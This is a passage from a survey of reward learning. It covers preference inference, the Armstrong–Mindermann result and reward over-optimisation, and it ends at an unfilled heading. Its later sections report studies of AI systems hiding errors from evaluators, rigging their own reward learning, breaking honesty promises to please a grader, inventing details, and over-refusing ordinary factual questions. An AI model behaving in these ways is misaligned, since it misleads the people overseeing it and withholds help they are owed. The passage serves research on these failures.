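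They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated grids, one of them with lava, and held out 10 grids in each set for evaluation. Rewards learned from the chosen feedback had zero regret in the held-out plain grids and almost none in the held-out lava grids, whether the feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse in every case, even though it came from slightly more environments (for demonstrations in the plain grids, 5.2 on average against 4.3), so the number of environments doesn't explain the difference.

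The type of feedback also mattered. With five pieces of feedback in one small grid, demonstrations were the most informative, as they were at first in the tests by Jeon and colleagues. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed down the weights most, because they can rank any two trajectories, even ones that start in different places. With randomly chosen feedback in the lava grids, emergency stops were more useful than comparisons, because stops tended to happen just before the robot entered lava, while two random trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

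These results show how much well-chosen evidence could achieve, but they depend on an unrealistic simulated teacher that knew the true weights and the dynamics of every training environment and never made a mistake. A real person who had forgotten about lava wouldn't know to choose a grid that contained it. The robot in He and Dragan's work picks the environments itself, so it at least doesn't need a teacher who knows the true reward.

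Comparisons can also resolve some of the ambiguity without a second environment. If a person watches one clip in which the door opens and another in which it is locked, their choice of the better result separates candidates A, B and C at once. This works only if people judge the results. The study by Knox and colleagues suggests they often judge the decision instead, and trying the door is the same decision in both clips.

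### When the robot's model of the world is slightly wrong

A robot may have to learn how its environment works from limited data, without being able to observe the environment's full state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses this case when the reward is learned from comparisons. The robot maintains a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation using its learned model of the environment. Errors in the model cause errors in the belief, which distort the features the robot assigns to each trajectory and therefore the reward it learns.

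They prove that, after t steps, the expected error in the belief is at most

(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) · B · (δ_obs + (3 − 2κ_obs)/2 · δ_dyn), with α = (1 − κ_dyn)(4 − 3κ_obs)

where δ_obs and δ_dyn are the errors in the learned models of observations and dynamics, and B limits the size of the features those models use. The two κ values measure overlap. If κ_dyn is 1, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and if κ_obs is 1, observations say nothing about the state. The result requires α to be below 1, so that old errors fade faster than new ones arrive.

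With κ_dyn = 0.8 and κ_obs = 0.5, for example, α is 0.5. If B is 1 and both model errors are 0.02, the average belief error never exceeds 0.08, and halving the model errors halves this limit. The error in the final reward comes from the limited number of comparisons, the inexact model, and a standard adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the data are uninformative. Collecting more comparisons reduces the first source of error but not the second.

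This result is compatible with the theorem that even a slightly wrong model of the dynamics can ruin the inferred reward, because the two rest on different assumptions. Zolnouri and Cayci give the robot a fixed list of reward features, assumed to be complete, limit the size of the weights, and use the learned model only to work out which states the trajectories passed through. Skalse and Abate allow any reward on any transition and use the model to explain why the person acted as they did.

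The requirement on α is demanding, particularly for irreversible events. Suppose an intact vase has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, and a broken one stays broken. The next-state distributions of an intact and a broken vase overlap by only 0.01, so κ_dyn can be no higher, and α is below 1 only if observations carry almost no information about the state. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so a robot that can see the vase clearly may still track it well, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case. Breaking the vase is the kind of event the owner most needs the robot to track correctly.

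## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

So far the robot has started with a model of the human, even if that model was wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what it could infer without one. If Sam takes a doughnut, the robot can't see whether Sam wanted it or wanted a salad and gave in. In a 2020 interview with Rohin Shah on AXRP, Daniel Filan said that to work out what people are trying to do, an agent has to work out how they are trying to do it.

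### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and limitations. The robot sees only the resulting policy:

p(R) = π

A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if together they produce it. The robot already knows the whole policy, as in Skalse and Abate's theorems, so further observation would give it no new information.

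Even then, every reward remains possible, because for any policy π there is a planner p that produces π whatever reward it receives (p(R) = π for every R). Sam may love doughnuts, hate them or care only about something unrelated. The policy doesn't narrow down the planner much either. It excludes a planner only if no reward would lead that planner to the policy. It can't exclude perfect rationality, since every policy is optimal for some reward.

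Skalse and Abate studied ambiguities that arise even when the robot knows the planner, and watching people in more environments can reduce them. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because it could turn wants into actions just as strangely in each new environment.

### Half of the greatest possible regret

A robot that can't learn the reward might still hope to find a policy that is tolerable under all of them. Let V(π) now be the total reward that the robot's own policy π earns under R. Its regret is max V − V(π). If the true reward is −R instead, the worst policy becomes the best, and the robot's regret is V(π) − min V. Adding the two gives

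Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = max V − min V

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy could have under R, so the robot must suffer at least half of it under either R or −R. Taking the reward with the widest gap between best and worst gives the general bound:

max Reg(π, R) over R ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′, R) over π′ and R

Suppose the robot orders Sam's lunch for five days, and a salad is worth 1 and a doughnut 0. If it orders k salads, its regret is 5 − k under that reward and k under the opposite one. The two add up to 5, so its worst-case regret is at least 2.5. If it tosses a coin each day, its expected regret is 2.5 under either reward.

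Armstrong and Mindermann took the bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for an agent whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar result for planning against the worst case. In its example, there are two states and two candidate rewards, each given for being in a different state. The agent can do no better than alternate between the states, and it loses half the attainable value under either reward. The cautious planner that kept Alice's robot off the lava would therefore help little here, because it needs some reason to rule out candidate rewards.

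### Five explanations of one week

Suppose Sam takes the doughnut from Monday to Thursday and the salad on Friday. The table compares temptation with four other explanations that fit these choices equally well. The last column shows the robot's regret over five days if Sam wants the salad.

| Explanation | Sam's reward | Sam's planner | What the robot orders | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | 1 for a salad, 0 for a doughnut | Gives in from Monday to Thursday | Salad every day | 0 |
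| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces this week whatever the reward | Anything | 0 to 5 |
| Perfectly rational | 1 for doing exactly what Sam did, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest reward | The same as Sam | 4 |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for doing exactly what Sam did, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest reward | The opposite of Sam | 1 |
| Tempted, with both signs reversed | −1 for a salad, 0 for a doughnut | Reverses the reward, then behaves like the tempted Sam | Doughnut every day | 5 |

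Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, perfectly rational and perfectly anti-rational explanations degenerate, because in each one either the reward or the planner adds almost nothing to the explanation. The anti-rational explanation gets four of Sam's five lunches right, but only because Sam slips on four days out of five. It would get four lunches wrong for someone who slipped on only one day.

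### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

Scientists face a similar problem, since countless theories fit any set of observations. They usually deal with it by preferring simpler theories, a principle known as Occam's razor, and this solves most problems of this kind. One would expect it to rule out the theory that a person perfectly pursues the opposite of everything they want.

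Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description. They start from the simplest planner and reward that together fit the person's behaviour. A short extra instruction runs that planner on that reward to produce the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate explanations, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy" or "give a reward of 1 for following this policy, and take the action with the highest reward". If the simplest explanation takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 200, each degenerate explanation takes at most 1,000,200 bits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so the true explanation and its sign-reversed version are about equally complex.

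Armstrong and Mindermann prove this only for what they call a reasonable programming language. Complexity depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the correct account of Sam is the single symbol 0 and every rival account is enormously long. They define a language as reasonable if the operations in their argument add at most a constant c to a program's length, where c must be a number that seems intuitively low. Everyday languages plausibly qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop. They describe these results as semi-formal because there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

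Two explanations of similar complexity can still differ greatly in probability. The usual prior based on Kolmogorov complexity halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a 10-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another. Simplicity could therefore still favour the truth over its mirror image. But which of them is shorter might depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which would be a poor reason to conclude that Sam likes salad.

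Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that this explanation has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify every such quirk, whereas in the degenerate explanations the person's error is either zero or the same at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating wants from errors. One reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* objected that the claims about human complexity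 had no experimental support.

The conjecture also has a logical weakness. If Sam's brain works by pursuing wants and making errors, an account of those wants and biases may be long and still be the shortest way to generate Sam's behaviour. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that account. A similar argument would make simplicity useless in physics, where "this exact history happens" is a degenerate law that fits everything, yet few people accept that conclusion. However, a robot that can predict everything Sam will do still has to decide what to order, whereas a physicist who can predict every event has nearly finished.

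Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting running time as well wouldn't penalise the indifferent explanation much, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring only a simple reward favours indifference, and requiring only a simple planner favours perfect rationality or its opposite. Even if the planner and the reward had to be equally complex, an explanation in which Sam is indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the rest could meet that requirement. Shah noted in his introduction to a post by Armstrong on the same result that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it as suggestive, but not conclusive, about the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simpler models.

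### The assumption that has to come from somewhere

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation can't establish. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β puts all of that prior on a single planner. This is a very strong normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that much weaker ones would be enough.

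They see their result as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". David Hume argued that statements about how things are never imply how they ought to be without a further premise. Here "is" corresponds to the behaviour and "ought" to the reward. The parallel is loose, because what Sam wants may itself be a fact about Sam's mind, but both inferences need a premise that the evidence doesn't contain.

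Even looking inside a person doesn't show what they want without some further assumption. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. That is its entire program, yet it fits several accounts of what the agent wants. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. Manipulative advertising raises the same problem in practice. When a person buys something after seeing such an advertisement, a system that assumes they are always rational will conclude that they really like the product.

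An agent's inner workings can still be good evidence of what it wants if someone knows how to interpret them. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. A program that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50% looks like the player who wants money. One that estimates them from the opponent's behaviour and calls when they are below 50% looks like the player who wants to lose. This inference works only if the variable named "cards" represents the cards, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

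An assumption can also be true but too weak. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that knows some reward readings are reliable, that only a few of the others are wrong, and that it can never get trapped. In the worst case, an agent that treats the readings only as evidence of the true reward can do almost as badly as possible. With ten unreliable states, it can lose an average of 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. This happens because it learns about each state only from that state's own reading, so they turned to settings where the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere. Similarly, Sam's remarks on Sunday might help the robot interpret Monday's doughnut.

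### Agreement, speech and known limits

People make judgements like these all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's mistakes must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour, because the theorem applies to people too. A programmer could build those assumptions into a robot. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people disagree. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions may therefore be enough to judge a simple case like Sam's lunch, but not to answer harder questions about how someone should live.

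The most obvious further evidence is what people say, but speech is also behaviour, so the robot needs a human model to interpret it. If Sam says after lunch, "I wish I'd had the salad", the remark might express real regret, or Sam might only want to please a health-conscious colleague. The degenerate explanations also still fit, because their planner produces the remark as well as the choice of the doughnut.

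In the discussion under his essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah considered a proposal to rely on what people say about how they want their lives to go. He pointed out that this assumes people may be mistaken in everything they do, but not in what they say on that subject. He thought this was better than most such assumptions, though people might, for example, ask for freedom from an AI system's persuasion when they would be better off hearing its arguments. A commenter replied that he himself was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. Shah answered that a reward inferred this way could still be close enough to lead to a great future.

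A language model's answers can differ from its actions, even though researchers can question it as much as they like. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers, then used those estimates to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, when they had no later moves to plan for. In every game, all the models earned more for themselves than their answers had implied. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in one game, where their answers suggested a fairly even split but their choices left their partners with little. The comparison doesn't show whether the answers or the choices are the better guide to what a model prefers.

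Known limits on human thinking offer another kind of evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they use limited time and mental effort well. A robot would then give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. If Sam orders salad the evening before but grabs a doughnut at the counter, the robot would trust the order. The paper argues that this assumption may avoid the problem that simplicity doesn't solve. It could, but only because the assumption is itself normative. An anti-rational Sam, who chooses worse after more thought, would behave the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that biases which look irrational today were efficient in the environments where people evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats evolution's goals as ours.

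### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Such assumptions matter most when an agent is supposed to do better than the people it learns from. Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which Shah included in a series on value learning, isolates the difficulty. Suppose a computer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano considers it wide open.

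Christiano argues that the usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, does not help here. A perfectly accurate model of Sam reproduces Sam's habit of eating doughnuts four days a week. To improve on Sam, the agent needs a model of Sam's errors that determines which behaviour to keep and which to discard, so modelling those errors is the main part of the problem. He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

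Shah uses the term "ambitious value learning" for the attempt to learn, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function that covers everything a person cares about. The function scores possible courses of events, and an AI system that maximises it is meant to make the world better than people could have done themselves. In *ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano illustrates the more modest aim of narrow value learning with an assistant that learns that he wants a Tuesday appointment arranged without inconveniencing anyone. The assistant may correct mistakes that he would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't use a theory of what he ultimately wants as a reason to pursue very different goals on his behalf.

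The theorem covers narrow tasks too, because someone who books an appointment for Tuesday might be perfectly anti-rational. But people usually come close to doing what they want in such tasks, so even a crude model of their errors is roughly right. That is why the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes were informative despite their detours. Christiano thinks the approach works for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company, where the agent would have to weigh consequences that people have never had to judge.

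He nevertheless thinks researchers have dismissed narrow value learning too quickly. Many of the goals people pursue as a means to other goals are fairly clear, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources or understanding their own wants better. An agent could pursue these as inventively as it can and leave the final goals to its users. It could also help people think through what they want and correct errors along the way, without knowing what they should conclude. This makes the inference easier but still relies on normative assumptions, because the agent has to distinguish a user who remains in control from one it has merely persuaded to agree.

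### Do language models supply the missing assumptions?

Human writing often includes judgements that a record of actions leaves out. People write that they gave in, that they regret a purchase, or that a friend is making a mistake. A language model trained on this writing could learn the assumptions people share without anyone listing them. This would not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model would learn people's interpretations of behaviour from their writing rather than derive them from the behaviour itself.

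*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a large dataset of human choices. Whether asked to predict people's choices or to simulate them, the models produced choices that were more rational than the real ones. On a second dataset, the models' inferences from someone else's choices were highly correlated with the inferences people made. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, so the models had learned how people interpret one another better than how people behave.

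The correlation is good evidence that language models can supply human-like assumptions. The models may therefore also share a human error and treat Sam's doughnuts as a better guide to Sam's wants than they are. Newer models may predict choices more accurately, since anyone can check a prediction against what people did. It is harder to check whether they have separated wants from mistakes correctly, because the only standard is other people's judgement, which is where the models got their assumptions.

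## What happens when an agent optimises a learned reward

A reward inferred from human signals is also a proxy for the true reward. It tends to be accurate for the kinds of behaviour people have judged and unreliable elsewhere. An agent that optimises it looks for whatever scores highest, including behaviour nobody has judged. Over-optimisation occurs when the agent pushes the learned reward so high that the true reward falls.

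### Low error, high regret

Suppose people have judged many runs of the cleaning robot. About half the runs are careful and half are hasty, but in one run out of a thousand the robot sweeps the mess under a rug. On a scale from 0 to 1, the owner values a careful run at 0.9, a hasty one at 0.6 and a hidden mess at 0. The learned reward matches the owner's values for careful and hasty runs but gives a hidden mess 1 because the floor looks spotless.

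The average error over these runs is 0.001, but the policy that maximises the learned reward hides the mess every time and has a regret of 0.9. If the robot had hidden the mess in one run out of a million, the average error would have been a thousand times smaller, but the regret would have been the same.

Low error does guarantee low regret if the data cover everything the agent might do. The regret can't exceed the error on the best behaviour plus the error on the behaviour the agent chooses. So if every behaviour makes up at least a share p of the data, and the average error is ε, the regret is at most ε/p. In the example p is 0.001, so the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. A language model can write so many different responses that nearly all of them have a share close to zero.

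Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. As people make more comparisons, the weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss approach the true weights in the directions that the comparisons cover. But they also constructed a choice among four options in which an agent that takes the option with the highest learned reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make. Learned rewards are least certain for options that people rarely compare, so one of those options can easily have the highest learned reward by mistake.

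### How the true reward rises and then falls

Developers usually limit how far optimisation can move a policy. They start from a reference policy, such as a language model before this stage of training, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. The standard penalty is a number λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of behaviour y under the new policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference policy. The policy that maximises the learned reward r̂ minus this penalty is

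π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y) / λ)

A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The table applies the formula to the cleaning robot, where the reference policy is the mix of runs that people judged.

| λ | Careful | Hasty | Hidden mess | Learned reward | True reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 81.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.22 |
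| 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 0.923 | 0.694 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.998 | 0.020 | 6.66 |

At first the robot mostly replaces hasty runs with careful ones, and both rewards rise. Once the hasty runs are gone, it can raise the learned reward further only by hiding the mess. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which the reference policy produces a bad output 2% of the time. The proxy in that example is positively correlated with quality in ordinary use, so it would look sound in a routine check.

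Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimised each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

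With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the growing loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it later predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

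The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects, as with the hidden mess. Simple random error would not have this effect. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates everything by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks outputs correctly.

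Some training methods skip the reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. The problem therefore comes from optimising against limited evidence, with or without a separate reward model.

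### Measurements from 2026

The gold reward doesn't always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built from the same two families. They put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and calculated the share of the gain in proxy reward that the gold reward did not match. At the end of training, this share was 41% to 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% to 66% for the Llama policies. The gold reward levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

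A flat average can hide large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked the models about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Before this training, the Qwen and Llama models invented details 83% and 95% of the time. After training against the Qwen reward model, they did so 97% to 100% of the time. Training against the Llama reward model reduced invention to 17% and 30%, but the policies also stopped answering 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model could check facts. The policies learned to produce what each scored highly, which was confident detail for the Qwen reward model and the appearance of diligence for the Llama one.

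In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples dropped by 0.43 while its proxy reward rose. The model cited more sources, used more legal jargon and wrote 86 more words per answer.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each response as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. The best of k draws lies roughly σ√(2 log k) above the average, so the data limit the possible gain. The distance from the reference policy limits it too, because a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K). Apart from constants, the achievable gain therefore grows as

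√(min(log M, K))

This suggests that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. It also implies that, when the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, although log M itself fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. The tests selected or reweighted existing responses, so they did not include reinforcement learning, which can produce responses the reference policy would almost never generate.

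### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A judge in these experiments sees the whole response, but people who evaluate a software agent may see only a log or a final answer, even when the agent ran hundreds of commands. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that such an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares runs by their expected reward under that belief. Standard training doesn't account for the evaluator's partial view, so it rewards the agent for how good a run looks.

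For each run, Lang and colleagues compare G, its true total reward, with G_obs, the total the evaluator would expect from what they saw:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

They define two failures by comparing the agent's policy with the truly optimal one. In deceptive inflation, the agent's policy looks better to the evaluator and leads the evaluator to overestimate its reward more on average. In overjustification, the agent's policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimation but gives up true reward to do so. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal one does not look best, the agent must exhibit at least one of these failures, assuming each state always produces the same observation.

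In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. It can install CUDA normally, install it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation.

Suppose half of all installation attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −8 and skipping the installation 0. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent skipped it, so the evaluator expects the outcome to be worth −2.

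| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 |

The agent learns to hide errors, which is the worst of the three policies. It would learn to install normally if the evaluator thought hidden failures were more than 50% likely.

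An evaluator who is too suspicious causes the other failure. In a second example, a successful installation of the Python library NumPy leaves the log silent unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the evaluator finds tedious to read. Suppose the installation is certain to succeed, success earns a reward of 5, and a long log reduces that reward by 1. If the evaluator thinks a silent log means success only 60% of the time and a skipped installation, with a reward of 0, the rest of the time, they value a silent log at 3. A long log shows success, so they value it at 4. The agent therefore writes a long log, even though a silent success has a true reward of 5.

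If the learning algorithm has an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs, it can correct for some of this. In four simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy, while training with such a model found it in three. Missing evidence remains a problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so comparing logs can't show how much the evaluator would mind the suppression.

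### Agents that influence what they learn

An agent that keeps learning while it acts can affect which reward it learns, as well as what evaluators see. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer as final. The banker's reward is easy to earn and gives 10, while the doctor's gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it maximises expected reward by asking the mother. Even if asking her reduced either reward by 1, the child would still ask her and get 9.

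Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable because the agent's actions change the reward it expects to learn. In an uninfluenceable process, the answer depends only on facts about the world, so asking is a way to learn those facts. The child's process would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed.

A learning process can prevent rigging and still let the agent interfere with it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded for losing. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose victory is rewarded, so reversing the rule doesn't change the average reward function. But the program will reverse it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

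An agent may also avoid learning which reward is correct. In a small gridworld, Armstrong and colleagues placed an agent between some money and a stethoscope, which represented two careers. The agent could ask its parents which career to pursue, and both were certain to say "doctor". Until it asked, it valued the two careers equally. It therefore went straight for the money without asking and counted a reward of 4.9, although it had earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward.

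Their remedy is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as asking the mother. The agent can then predict her answer but can't change it by avoiding her. In the same gridworld, this agent fetched the stethoscope at once and earned 0.9. But someone has to define the default and what its answers mean in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, yet people would want to modify it if they had defined the default badly.

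### Siding with the grader

A trained model can also learn to work out what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, will reward, and then do it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

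Researchers train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour. They leave the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

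They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

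The later model was therefore more honest than the earlier one when the documents said honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when they said it wouldn't be. Across 14 coding evaluations, models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Their choices between other authorities changed little. In a separate comparison, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

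Unlike over-optimisation of a faulty reward model, reward-seeking can develop even if every score in training is correct. The CoinRun agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin was also trained on correct rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves differently from one with the intended goal only when it predicts that the grader's scores will depart from what the developer wants, or when no grader is present.

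### Staying close to a reference policy

The KL penalty discourages the agent from moving towards behaviour that people never judged. In the robot example, a λ of 0.05 captures nearly all the available gain, but nobody could choose that value without knowing the true reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping reinforcement learning early, and that it did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

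*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a reason to stay close to a reference policy, based on nearly the same premise as inverse reward design. It defines a proxy as a reward that is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow as long as people drive normally. But when self-driving cars in a simulation optimised it, they blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. Inverse reward design makes a stronger assumption than correlation, namely that optimising the proxy leads to good behaviour in the training environment.

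From this definition Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee like the one Liu and colleagues later used for worst-case planning. If r is the correlation and G the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the true reward is sure to improve when

G > √((1 − r²) · χ²)

The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ π²/π_ref − 1, penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. As λ falls from 0.05 to 0.01 in the robot table, KL rises about tenfold, from 0.69 to 6.66, while χ² rises more than 800-fold, from 1.1 to 955.

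The guarantee also requires measuring χ² over both the states the agent reaches and the actions it takes there. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step changed the actions little but drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand, and optimising the proxy without a penalty gave −599 thousand. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, no better than the reference, while a χ² penalty on states and actions gave −47.6 thousand. For a language model, where measuring over actions alone is equivalent to measuring over states and actions, χ² scored only slightly higher than KL, at 16.94 against 16.81. Each penalty result uses the strength that worked best, which the researchers could identify only because the simulations included a true reward.

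No penalty of this kind removes faults that the reference policy already has. Wang and colleagues' models tended to agree with a user's wrong suggestion about as much after reinforcement learning as before it.

### Ensembles and worst-case rewards

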